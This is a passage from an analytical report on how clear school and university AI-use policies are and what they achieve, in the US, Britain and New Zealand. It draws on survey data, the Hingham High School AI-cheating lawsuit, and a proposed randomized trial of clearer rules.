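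Leaving AI rules to teachers also gives them more work. Katie Fry Hester, the state senator who sponsored Maryland's law, told Stateline that teachers felt "they had to navigate artificial intelligence entirely on their own". A teacher with five classes may have to write rules for dozens of assignments, explain them to parents and defend them when a student objects. Even a confident teacher would find that easier if the district supplied wording to start from.

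The two positions are compatible if the district defines a short scale and teachers choose a level for each assignment. For example, "Level 2" could mean in every classroom that AI may help with the outline and grammar but not the writing. Rules would still vary, but students would have only one set of terms to learn, and the district could set a default for assignments with no level marked. This seems the best answer to the objection about inconsistency, since teachers could still decide what suits the task and students wouldn't have to guess what the teacher meant.

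Several authorities have moved toward tiered rules for AI use without fully putting them in place. Ohio has a tiered scale of student AI use, but KJK notes that it is in a separate teaching resource, so a district that adopts the model policy word for word doesn't adopt the scale. New York City's draft of March 2026 sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red but largely left student use to individual teachers. Hundreds of parents testified against it, and in September the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium that affects nearly 600,000 younger students. Miami-Dade's school board asked in August 2025 for "a tiered framework teachers can apply to classroom tasks and assignments". A year later the district apparently hadn't published one, though it had given its high school students access to Google's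 Gemini.

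## How universities and schools in other countries compare

In December 2024, 80% of British university students agreed that their institution had a clear policy on using generative AI in assessments. Stanford HAI cites this figure in the same chapter as the 6% for American teachers. Much of the 13-fold difference comes from who answered and which rules they were judging, but some of it is probably real.

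### Why British students call their policies clear

The 80% comes from *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), a study for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. Kortext, which sells AI study tools, sponsored the survey. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,041 full-time undergraduates, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

A year earlier, the share was 63%. *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) reports a survey of 1,250 undergraduates, in which 37% strongly agreed and 27% somewhat agreed with the statement "My institution has a clear policy on using generative AI for assessed work." These rounded figures add up to 64%, which is probably why Stanford HAI reports a rise of 16 points and not 17.

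Freeman credits the universities, which had "continued to clarify their policies". That is a plausible main reason, but students also had more reason to learn the rules, because the share using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in the same year. In the first survey, 14% of students didn't know whether the policy was clear. If most of them looked it up once they started using AI, the share calling the policy clear would have risen by several points even if no university had changed its policy.

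New students may also have contributed to the rise. In the first survey, 69% of first-years agreed that the policy was clear, compared with 58% of third-years, perhaps because the first-years had started their courses after ChatGPT came out and heard about AI from the beginning. If every year group had reached 69% by the next winter, that would account for about six points of the 17-point rise. HEPI also switched pollsters between the surveys, from the university admissions service UCAS to Savanta, and the two may reach different kinds of students.

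The 80% figure is now two years old. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report on 1,054 undergraduates surveyed in December 2025 but give no new figure for clear policies. They write that students "still feel uncertain about what is acceptable" and recommend guidance for each assessment. One sign of improvement is that the share of students who said the risk of a cheating accusation made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% to 42%. But students were almost evenly split on whether their institution encouraged them to use AI, with 37% agreeing and 36% disagreeing.

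Students can find a policy clear and still not know what to do. One student told Freeman that AI was "not banned but not advised", and that lecturers said they used it themselves. Another described a university that called AI use misconduct while campus posters encouraged it. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which drew more than 45,000 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries, found that most students can't say whether their assessments permit AI. British students may be better informed than most, but the survey questions also differ. A policy can clearly tell students to follow the instructions for each assignment, but this doesn't help them when an assignment has no instructions on AI.

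A fairer American comparison for the 80% is the EdWeek Research Center's survey from the same month, in which 60% of educators disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. At most 40% agreed, half the British share. Both surveys asked people whether they agreed with a statement, so the response scale can't explain much of the gap. Among students, the ratio is also about two to one. In the first HEPI survey, 37% of undergraduates strongly agreed that the policy was clear, while about 18% of all American school students called theirs "extremely clear" in 2025.

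The remaining gap may come from how much the rules have to cover. HEPI asked only about assessed work. An American teacher judging a school's AI policy may also be thinking of lesson planning, marking, student records and the chatbots that ten-year-olds can open on a school laptop. Students at a university with a good rule on essays and no rules on these other matters could still reasonably agree with HEPI's statement.

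### What the British policies contain

Outsiders can't find many of the policies that students call clear. Illingworth (*What UK university AI policies actually do*, 2026) searched for the AI policies of 163 British institutions on 16 February 2026, using only pages that don't require a login. He found policies for 96 of them. For the other 41%, the policy was missing, behind a login or on a page that no longer worked. Three-quarters of the Russell Group, an association of research universities, had a public policy, compared with 18% of specialist institutions such as conservatoires.

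This doesn't contradict the students' answers, because students can log in and few of them attend small specialist institutions. It also came 14 months after they answered.

Illingworth's main complaint is that the policies use the language of education to enforce compliance. A keyword count classed 86% of the 96 policies as educational. But when he read 19 of them closely, he judged only five to be genuinely educational and eight to be mainly about detecting misconduct. He chose the 19 for variety, so the counts from his close reading can't be taken as national shares.

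Some of the features Illingworth criticises would make a policy clearer, even if students disliked it. Loughborough University has students save the AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the tool and reference it. Illingworth calls this an audit trail, which is fair, but the steps also define what "disclose AI use" means, which many American school policies leave open. The University of Southampton lists acceptable and unacceptable uses and warns of lower marks for breaking the rules.

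Durham University's AI policy, one of Illingworth's favourites, is more than 9,000 words long and includes a 17-row table of guidance. It may be the best example of a comprehensive policy, but its length makes it hard to take in, and Illingworth concedes that students probably won't read it all the way through.

The University of Stirling has a five-level scale for AI use in assessments, ranging from a ban to creative use, so that staff and students have the same terms for each assessment. Several American authorities have discussed this kind of scale without fully adopting one. Illingworth considers Stirling's scale sound but sometimes lacking in detail.

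Universities could also add AI rules to their misconduct frameworks, which were older than their AI guidance in every case Illingworth examined. He thinks this made the guidance more punitive, but it probably also made it quicker to write. By CoSN's count, American districts have been slower to add AI to their equivalent, the academic integrity rules.

### What university staff report

American faculty are much less likely than British students to report an AI policy. In a survey for *The AI Challenge* (2026), by Elon University and AAC&U, an association of American colleges, 48% of faculty members said their institution had written "specific guidelines and policies", 39% said it hadn't, and 13% didn't know. Stanford HAI cites this survey when it writes that 48% of institutions now have policies on acceptable uses of generative AI, but the figure is a share of faculty members. AAC&U and Elon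 call the survey of 1,057 people non-scientific and warn against generalising from it.

Stanford HAI made the same change when it described the 6% of teachers as a share of institutions. Its claim that the university figure has risen by nine points since 2025 is also doubtful. A likely source for the earlier figure is a study by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff. *AI Governance · Higher Education · 30 Universities · 10 Countries · 2026* (sanand0, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE found in 2025 that 39% of institutions had an acceptable use policy that covered AI. If that is the baseline, the nine points are the difference between two surveys with different questions, and are weak evidence of how fast universities are writing policies.

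Elon University's announcement of the results, *Elon/AAC&U national survey*, changed the wording again. It says that 48% of faculty reported "clear, campus-wide guidelines", but the survey hadn't asked whether the guidelines were clear. Adding "clear" makes universities look better, whereas dropping "comprehensive" from the teachers' result made schools look worse.

In *The AI Challenge*, the full report on the survey, Watson and Rainie (2026) found that 87% of faculty members had created an AI policy for their students, while only 35% said their department had written one. An American student may therefore have a clear rule in nearly every course even if the university has no policy.

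Those rules are likely to conflict, because faculty disagree about what counts as cheating. In the survey, 52% of faculty said it was cheating for a student to ask AI for a detailed outline and then follow it to write the paper, much like the student with the *Gatsby* essay. Another 29% called this legitimate, and 18% weren't sure. By comparison, 64% called it legitimate to use AI to brainstorm and refine ideas for a project. Many faculty members evidently distinguish between brainstorming and outlining, a distinction that Ohio's model policy for schools leaves unclear.

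Other counts of university policies are lower still:

- In a survey by the online course company Coursera, only 26% of academics said their university had a policy on AI use, according to MacGregor (2026), in *AI in HE*. The survey covered 4,200 educators and students in India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- D2L's *AI is here now what*, published by a company that sells teaching software, puts the share of institutions with a formal AI policy at 32% in 2026, up from 3% in 2023. Half of faculty didn't believe that their institution's policy worked.

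Coursera's result is harder to reconcile with the British figure, since British academics were among those who answered. They may be better informed than academics in the other four countries, but the 26% combines all five. Staff and students could also disagree about the same university. A student who has read one page on AI in assessments may call it a clear policy, while a lecturer who wants to know whether AI may draft feedback may say the university has no AI policy. Only a survey that put HEPI's question to British lecturers could show how much of the 80% depends on asking students.

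Even leading universities leave many decisions about AI to individual courses. sanand0 compared 30 universities in ten countries, 26 of which had issued a policy. All 26 required people to declare their use of AI and allowed courses to set stricter rules.

### Schools in England

England's schools look much worse than Britain's universities on AI policy. Hale reported that only 2% had a formal AI strategy, although AI was already part of everyday teaching (*New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*, 30 June 2026).

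This 2% is not comparable to the American 6%, because it is the share of schools with a strategy document, while the 6% reflects teachers' opinions of their school's policy. A strategy is usually a plan for what a school wants from AI, such as which tools to buy and how to train staff. A school can have rules on AI in coursework without having a strategy, and the reverse is also possible. The English figure therefore does not show how many schools have rules on AI or how many teachers understand them.

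There is better reason to think that English schools want more help. On 9 September 2026, Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* reported that the House of Commons Education Committee had heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI. Such testimony is good evidence that the problem exists, but it can't show how many schools have it.

### Schools in New Zealand

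New Zealand has the most useful foreign evidence on schools, because the Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that evaluates the country's schools, asked leaders separately about different kinds of policy. ERO gathered the data for *Ready or not* (2026) in the first school term of that year. It surveyed 472 school leaders, 859 teachers, 1,587 students and 889 parents, visited eight schools, and spoke to 129 people in interviews and focus groups. The study covered English-medium state and state-integrated schools with students in Year 5 (about age nine) and above.

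The results depend heavily on the type of policy:

| What the policy covers | Leaders who reported one |
|---|---|
| AI in assessments, secondary schools | More than three in four |
| Students' use of AI for learning, all schools | About one in three |
| Data privacy and security when teachers use AI | At most about three in ten |
| AI in assessments, primary schools | Fewer than one in four |

A legal or official requirement most likely explains the highest figure. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority, which runs the national school qualifications, requires secondary schools to cover AI in their assessment policies. It bans generative AI from external assessments. For work that schools assess themselves, the rule depends on the standard the student is working towards. The Ministry of Education's guidance on teaching and learning is much looser. It recommends that schools set their own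 rules but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require or ban any specific tools.

This supports Britten's view that mandates work more reliably than guidance, but the comparison is imperfect because secondary schools would have more reason than primary schools to write assessment rules even if nobody required them. Even with the requirement, up to a quarter of secondary leaders didn't report having a policy.

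ERO classed about three in four schools as "unplanned" in their approach to AI and about one in four as "planned" or "strategic". It judged each school's whole approach, including guidance, training and chances to practise, and a school could do well on all of these without a formal strategy document. The figures therefore don't show that New Zealand's schools are 12 times as likely as England's to have a strategy.

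Countries match most closely in what school leaders report about rules for students. About a third of New Zealand's school leaders had a policy on students' use of AI for learning in early 2026, and 31% of American public schools had a written policy on student use in December 2024. The American figure has probably risen since then, so New Zealand may be somewhat behind. In both countries, most schools had left the matter to individual teachers or not dealt with it.

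ERO adds that existing guidance is "not always useful", but it reports how many schools have AI policies, not how many teachers find them clear. Schools told ERO that they wanted national guidance to make the rules more consistent. ERO recommends national policies for teachers and students, with separate versions for primary and secondary schools. About three-quarters of parents and half of students wanted help using AI appropriately for schoolwork, while only a third of leaders said their school explicitly taught students how to use AI for learning.

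## What unclear rules do, and whether clearer ones help

People who call for clearer AI policies usually expect them to save teachers time, reduce stress or keep students out of trouble. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from interviews and one-time surveys, which make it hard to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of the school that wrote it.

### Policies and teachers' time

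The most favourable figure comes from the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Unlocking Six Weeks a Year With AI* (2025). Teachers at schools with an AI policy saved an average of 2.3 hours a week by using AI, compared with 1.7 hours at schools without one, a difference of 36 minutes. Gallup calls this a 26% greater "AI dividend", but that percentage is calculated from the larger number. Calculated from 1.7 hours, as is usual, the gain is 35%.

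Gallup surveyed 2,232 public school teachers from RAND's panel between 18 March and 11 April 2025. Teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly said whether it saved time, took more time or made no difference, and estimated any weekly difference to the nearest half hour. Gallup removed the most extreme estimates and added up the rest across six tasks, including making worksheets, grading and administrative work. Nobody timed the teachers, and they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The comparison between schools may still hold if teachers everywhere guess too high. But schools with a policy may also promote AI as a time-saver, which may lead their teachers to overestimate the savings more.

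About half of the gap exists because more teachers use AI at schools with a policy. Seventy percent of them had used it for work that year, against 60% at schools without one. The averages must include teachers who don't use AI, because weekly users alone reported saving 5.9 hours. If users saved the same amount of time at both kinds of school, the higher share of users would raise the average from 1.7 hours to about 2.0 (1.7 × 70/60). The remaining 0.3 hours must come from each user saving more time at schools with a policy, perhaps because more of them use AI every week.

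A policy could cause both differences. A teacher who doesn't know whether AI is allowed may avoid it, and one who has written permission may use it more. But the use may also have come first, because a school where many teachers already use AI has more reason to write a policy. Training is another possible cause. Only 31% of teachers had learned to use AI through their school or district, and schools that organise training are probably also more likely to write rules.

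Location is a weaker explanation. Suburban teachers were more likely to use AI (65%) than urban teachers (58%) or those in towns and rural areas (57%). Even if all the teachers with a policy worked in suburbs and all the others worked elsewhere, location would produce a gap of only seven or eight points, and the real split is surely much less extreme. Chance is also unlikely to explain the ten-point difference in use, because about 420 teachers, 19% of the sample, said their school had a policy.

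That 19% may also be too low, because 34% of teachers told RAND in the same season that they had a policy on AI. Some of the teachers Gallup counted as having no policy may therefore have had one, in which case the comparison could understate a real difference between the two groups.

Gallup asked only whether a policy existed, so its result doesn't show that clearer policies save more time. A clear rule against teachers using AI would save them no time. Gallup's finding about students' confidence has the same problem. In schools that allow AI in at least some circumstances, 57% of students expected to know how to use it in daily life after graduating, compared with 32% in schools that don't allow it. Walton Family Foundation and Gallup present this as an effect of school policies, but it compares allowing AI with banning it, and a ban may be the clearest kind of policy.

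### Expectations and burnout

Gallup's link between AI guidance and burnout is much weaker. Ash and Senseman end their article on AI guidance by warning that ambiguity has "a lasting impact on educators", because unrealistic and unclear expectations are associated with higher burnout and lower engagement. The supporting figures are in the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Closing the Expectations Gap* (2026), the full report on the survey in which a third of teachers had no AI guidance.

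Teachers rated how realistic it was for them to demonstrate "what excellent teaching looks like". Of those who found this expectation unrealistic, 77% felt burned out very often or always, compared with 21% of those who found it extremely realistic. The question wasn't about AI, and it measured how realistic the expectation was, not how clear. A teacher who must bring every pupil up to grade level by June has a clear target but may find it impossible.

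The survey's question on communication is more relevant. Among teachers who rated their leaders' communication about school policies as fair or poor, 65% were frequently burned out, compared with 27% of those who rated it very good or excellent. Teachers with the best communication were also more likely to find the expectations for excellent teaching very or extremely clear (72%, compared with 10% of those with the worst). A principal who explains AI rules badly probably explains other rules badly too, so unclear AI rules may account for very little of the difference in burnout.

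It is also uncertain which came first. An already exhausted teacher may judge both the job's demands and the people in charge more harshly. School poverty could also cause missing guidance and burnout to occur in the same schools, even if neither affects the other. In the highest-need schools, 18% of teachers called the expectations for excellent teaching unrealistic, compared with 10% in the wealthiest. Teachers in the highest-need schools were also less likely to have guidance on using AI to make worksheets and assignments (49%, compared with 59%).

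The press release for the survey, the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026), goes further and says that unrealistic demands and a lack of role clarity are "driving burnout". A survey taken once can't establish that. Gallup asked the same 2,069 teachers about AI guidance and burnout, so it could at least have compared burnout among teachers with and without formal guidance, but its report doesn't include that comparison.

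### Accusations and penalties

The harm to students most often blamed on unclear rules is punishment for something they didn't know was wrong or didn't do. Laird and colleagues asked teachers of grades 6 to 12 what had happened at their school to students who used AI on an assignment or were accused of it. Depending on the year, 35% to 38% knew of a student who had lost credit after the school proved cheating with AI. Between 12% and 17% reported each of the other three outcomes, which were failing a class, receiving detention or a suspension, and facing an accusation that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong.

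These are shares of teachers, and the share of students affected could be far smaller. Suppose a school has 1,000 students and 60 teachers, and every teacher hears about one wrongly accused student. All 60 could then truthfully report a case, although it involved only 0.1% of the students. Teachers' reports could also miss cases, since a teacher may never hear about an accusation in a colleague's class.

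The last category also combines students who did nothing wrong with students who cheated but left no proof. Respondents weren't asked what the school's rules were, so there is no way to tell which cases a clearer policy would have prevented.

Laird and colleagues reported that penalties had not increased significantly, even though more schools were permitting AI and detection software was playing a growing role. Clearer permission may have kept more students out of trouble as use increased, but teachers may also have given up on cases they couldn't prove. Seventy-one percent of teachers said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was the student's own.

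Fear of an accusation can affect even students who are never accused. Roughly a third of the high school students in CDT's survey worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly, a broader concern that may include a detector flagging their own writing. In December 2025, 42% of undergraduates at British universities said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI. Some of that fear is intended, because a policy is supposed to deter students from using forbidden help, but it is harmful when it stops them from using help that the rules allow.

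Interviews with university students and faculty suggest that a rule's effect on students depends on its wording as well as its clarity. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen and Yuan (2026) identified nine recurring rules in university policies and discussed them with 20 students and 20 faculty members. The rule "Passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty" could lead students to hide their use of AI for fear of scrutiny. Another, "Students are accountable for any inaccurate, biased, or unethical content", could encourage them to take responsibility for what they submitted and to be open about using AI.

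Both sentences are easy to understand. If a school replaced a vague policy with a clear threat, fewer students might therefore admit using AI, which would make the policy harder to enforce. The evidence comes from interviews with 40 people about the rules, and interviews can't show how many students would disclose their use under each one. A university could easily test the difference by printing one sentence or the other on otherwise identical assignments.

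The interviews also showed extra work for teachers, who had to approve requests to use AI, interpret what counted as acceptable, and enforce rules without a reliable way to check whether students had followed them. The approval work matters for American schools because the most common type of district policy in Britten's study allows AI only when the teacher authorises it. Making such a policy clearer could bring teachers more requests.

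### A punishment under a handbook that did not mention AI

In December 2023, staff at Hingham High School in Massachusetts decided that two students had cheated with AI on a project for an Advanced Placement history class. That year's student handbook didn't mention AI. One student's parents sued the school's staff and the local school committee, asking a federal court to clear their son's disciplinary record and raise his grade for the year from a C-plus to a B. Magistrate Judge Levenson (2024) set out the facts and ruled on the parents' request for immediate relief in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

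The two students were writing a script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. They pasted in text that Grammarly had generated without crediting it, and the footnotes cited books that don't exist. The document's revision history showed that one of the students had spent about 52 minutes on the script, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. When teachers questioned him, he admitted using Grammarly.

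The school gave him a Saturday detention and zeros for his notes and draft script, but let him start again alone on a new topic. The National Honor Society, a school honours club, turned him down but admitted him several months later. His teacher calculated that he would have finished the year with a B-minus if she had graded the work on quality alone.

Hingham's handbook defined cheating by example, including "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment". It defined plagiarism as copying or closely imitating another author's words and ideas without permission and passing them off as one's own. According to Education Week, the lawsuit said that the school had no AI policy that year and that neither the teacher nor the assignment materials had prohibited AI. The teacher, however, said she had told the class that they could use AI to brainstorm a topic but not for their notes, script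 or final project.

In the first week of the year, the student's English teacher had also taught a lesson on academic integrity and shared a page telling students not to use AI "unless explicitly permitted and instructed". The page also told them to credit AI every time they used it and attach the whole exchange. The student testified that he thought these rules covered only English. One slide from the lesson gave him some support because it described the policies "for this class", but others referred to schoolwork in general. Levenson treated the lesson only as evidence of what the student had learned, because the school had punished him under the handbook.

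The case therefore depended on whether a general rule covers a technology that it doesn't name. The parents argued that the handbook didn't expressly prohibit what their son had done, and that a chatbot isn't an "author" whose words anyone can steal. Levenson rejected both arguments on 20 November 2024. Nobody claimed that the school had authorised students to paste in AI text without credit. A student can also plagiarise works with no identifiable author, such as those attributed to Homer. Even if the handbook hadn't covered what he did, earlier decisions allow schools to punish conduct that no rule specifically forbids, because school rules don't have to be as detailed as criminal law.

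In a preliminary ruling, the judge refused the parents an injunction, a court order that would have applied while the case went on, and found that they were unlikely to win. Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family's bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024) reported that the family's lawyer said the case would continue, while a former deputy attorney general thought the family had almost no chance left at trial. The school's motion to dismiss the whole suit was still undecided. Laird and colleagues described the suit as pending in October 2025, but cited only an article from a year earlier. No final ruling seems to have been reported since.

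Hingham won on unusually easy facts, and Levenson described the issue as "not particularly nuanced". A student who had a chatbot outline an essay on *The Great Gatsby* could much more plausibly claim to be confused, but might not have a better legal case. In a 1970 decision, a judge suggested that a severe penalty without a specific rule might be unconstitutional. The Hingham parents could not name any case in the following 54 years in which a court had applied that idea to bad grades or Saturday detentions. Courts are unlikely to help students who receive penalties of this size for misreading a vague rule, so those students have to rely on the school's fairness.

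A clearer handbook probably wouldn't have changed what the student did. His parents' lawyer conceded that the student hadn't considered the existing handbook's definitions while working on the project. Hingham's next handbook expressly prohibited unauthorised AI, which gives families less to argue about after a punishment but helps only students who know about the rule beforehand. A statement that the English department's rules applied in every class might have done more, by removing the confusion the student described. But the judge thought that confusion sounded like an excuse made up afterwards. Six months after the project, the student had told the district that the English lesson was "an academic honesty point".

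Even a policy that lists every permitted use of AI can't settle a dispute about proof that a student used it. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide for institutions, describes a student at Adelphi University in New York whose essay a detection service had scored as 100% AI-generated. The university found him guilty of a violation, and he sued. On 28 January 2026, the court refused to dismiss his case.

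### Whether teachers need conversation more than rules

In autumn 2026, Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving published *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook*, in which Tench, Weinstein and colleagues are sceptical of relying on rules. They drew on a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 public school teachers and principals, and interviewed 12 educators and 31 young people aged 15 to 19.

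Among educators who had faced a dilemma related to AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described something to do with cheating. These figures show what educators think of first when AI causes them trouble, but not what share of all teachers were dealing with cheating, because they exclude those who hadn't faced a dilemma.

The researchers think this focus on cheating hides a more serious problem. Teachers learn about students from how they write, what they ask and how both change over the year, and they lose that information when a chatbot does the work. They then develop a hunch that a student has used AI, which the study calls "AI-dar" and which the teacher can't prove or the student disprove. Some students write worse than they can so that nobody will flag their work. A 16-year-old described the situation as "kind of like a hellscape for both students and teachers".

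On this view, more rules and more detection would push teachers further into the role of referee. Some educators already felt limited by their school's AI policy, whether it encouraged AI or restricted it. Tench and colleagues want teachers to act as coaches instead, talking with students about their values, pressures and choices. They offer five classroom activities for this, designed with educators and young people, and argue that teachers already have the skills for these conversations and don't need to become AI experts.

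*To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of university computer science instructors, reaches a similar conclusion. It counts changes to teaching and grading as part of an AI policy. Based on instructors' accounts, it argues that policies built around assessment address AI use only indirectly. An instructor who changes assessments so that students who relied on AI do badly is hoping that those students will change how they study, and the students are harmed if they don't. The study recommends talking openly about AI, showing students good ways to use it, and setting more low-stakes work that lets them see what they haven't understood.

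Conversation doesn't settle what a student may do with AI or what happens to a student who does something else. A student and a teacher can talk honestly about outlining an essay with AI and still disagree about whether it was cheating when the grade is due. The Hingham student's account of his English lesson included the advice to "use your own intuition about right and wrong", which is reasonable but a poor basis for punishing a student.

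One of the five activities partly answers this objection. In "Align on the Line", a class lists possible uses of AI, places each one on a map of what is acceptable and decides where to draw the line, ideally before a unit or assignment begins. This produces a rule that students probably understand better than a paragraph in a handbook. But the rule covers only that class, so it doesn't help students in their other classes. The class also can't permit what the district forbids, or decide on its own how the school will respond when someone breaks the rule.

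The study's subtitle calls for agency, "not just new rules", so the study isn't proposing to do without policies. The disagreement is mostly about what schools should do first, and neither side has much evidence. A survey and interviews can show that suspicion is common and that students feel it, but not that classes which hold these conversations end up with less suspicion or less cheating than classes that receive a one-page rule.

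Where students get no explanation of the rules, a default rule from the district is probably the more urgent step, since it would also give each class something definite to discuss.

### Trials of clearer rules

Experiments on AI rules themselves are hard to find. The nearest, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), tested a lesson. In the eighth week of a compulsory introductory computer science course at a large public university in North America, researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions of a lab on using AI ethically for learning.

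Students took a test at the start of the semester and another right after the lab, both at home, where they could use chatbots. They took a third test on paper about six weeks later, during the supervised final exam and without AI, so the researchers could check what students could do alone. In the trial, brief instruction improved "learning-oriented prompting", meaning that students were more likely to ask a chatbot for help in ways that support learning.

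Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Gallup's comparison of schools, because better-organised students were no more likely to be in one group than in another. But the groups differed in what they were taught, not in what the course allowed. The result therefore supports showing students how to use AI well, as *To Police or to Guide* recommends, but it doesn't show whether a clear rule without a lesson would have had any effect.

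Changes over time don't show whether clearer rules help either. Within a year, British undergraduates became much more likely to call their university's AI policy clear, but their use of generative AI for assessed work also rose steeply. Wider use could therefore explain any rise in misconduct, while any fall could be due to better detection or easier assignments rather than clearer rules. American state mandates may allow a better comparison. Ohio's districts all faced the same deadline in July 2026, so researchers could compare changes there with changes in a similar state without a mandate, if both were surveyed beforehand.

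A direct trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could give half of a district's classes a short written rule on AI and leave the other half with whatever they have now. The best way to measure clarity would be to ask students and their teacher separately about a case such as the *Gatsby* outline and see whether their answers match. Researchers should also count accusations, successful appeals, and students who disclosed using AI.

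*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) contains questions that such a trial could borrow. Its survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont asks whether the AI policy in most of their classes is clear, with separate "no" answers for having no policy and having a vague one. The AI Index's 6% may combine the two. The survey also asks how likely students are to use AI if a class prohibits it, allows it with citation, doesn't restrict it or has no explicit policy. The answers measure intentions, so a trial would still need to observe what students did.

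A trial of clearer rules would need a manageable number of classes. Gallup found that 47% of students had wanted to use AI but weren't sure they were allowed to. If a clear rule cut that to 37%, a trial that assigned students individually would need about 7.84 × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.37 × 0.63)/0.10², or 378 students in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

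But students in the same class hear the same teacher, so each additional classmate adds less information than a student from another class would. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of students in a class and *ρ* measures how alike classmates' answers are. Assuming 25 students in a class and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group would need about 1,285 students, or 52 classes. If teachers with classes in both groups carried the rule from one to the other, the researchers would have to assign whole schools instead, and the trial would need to be much larger.
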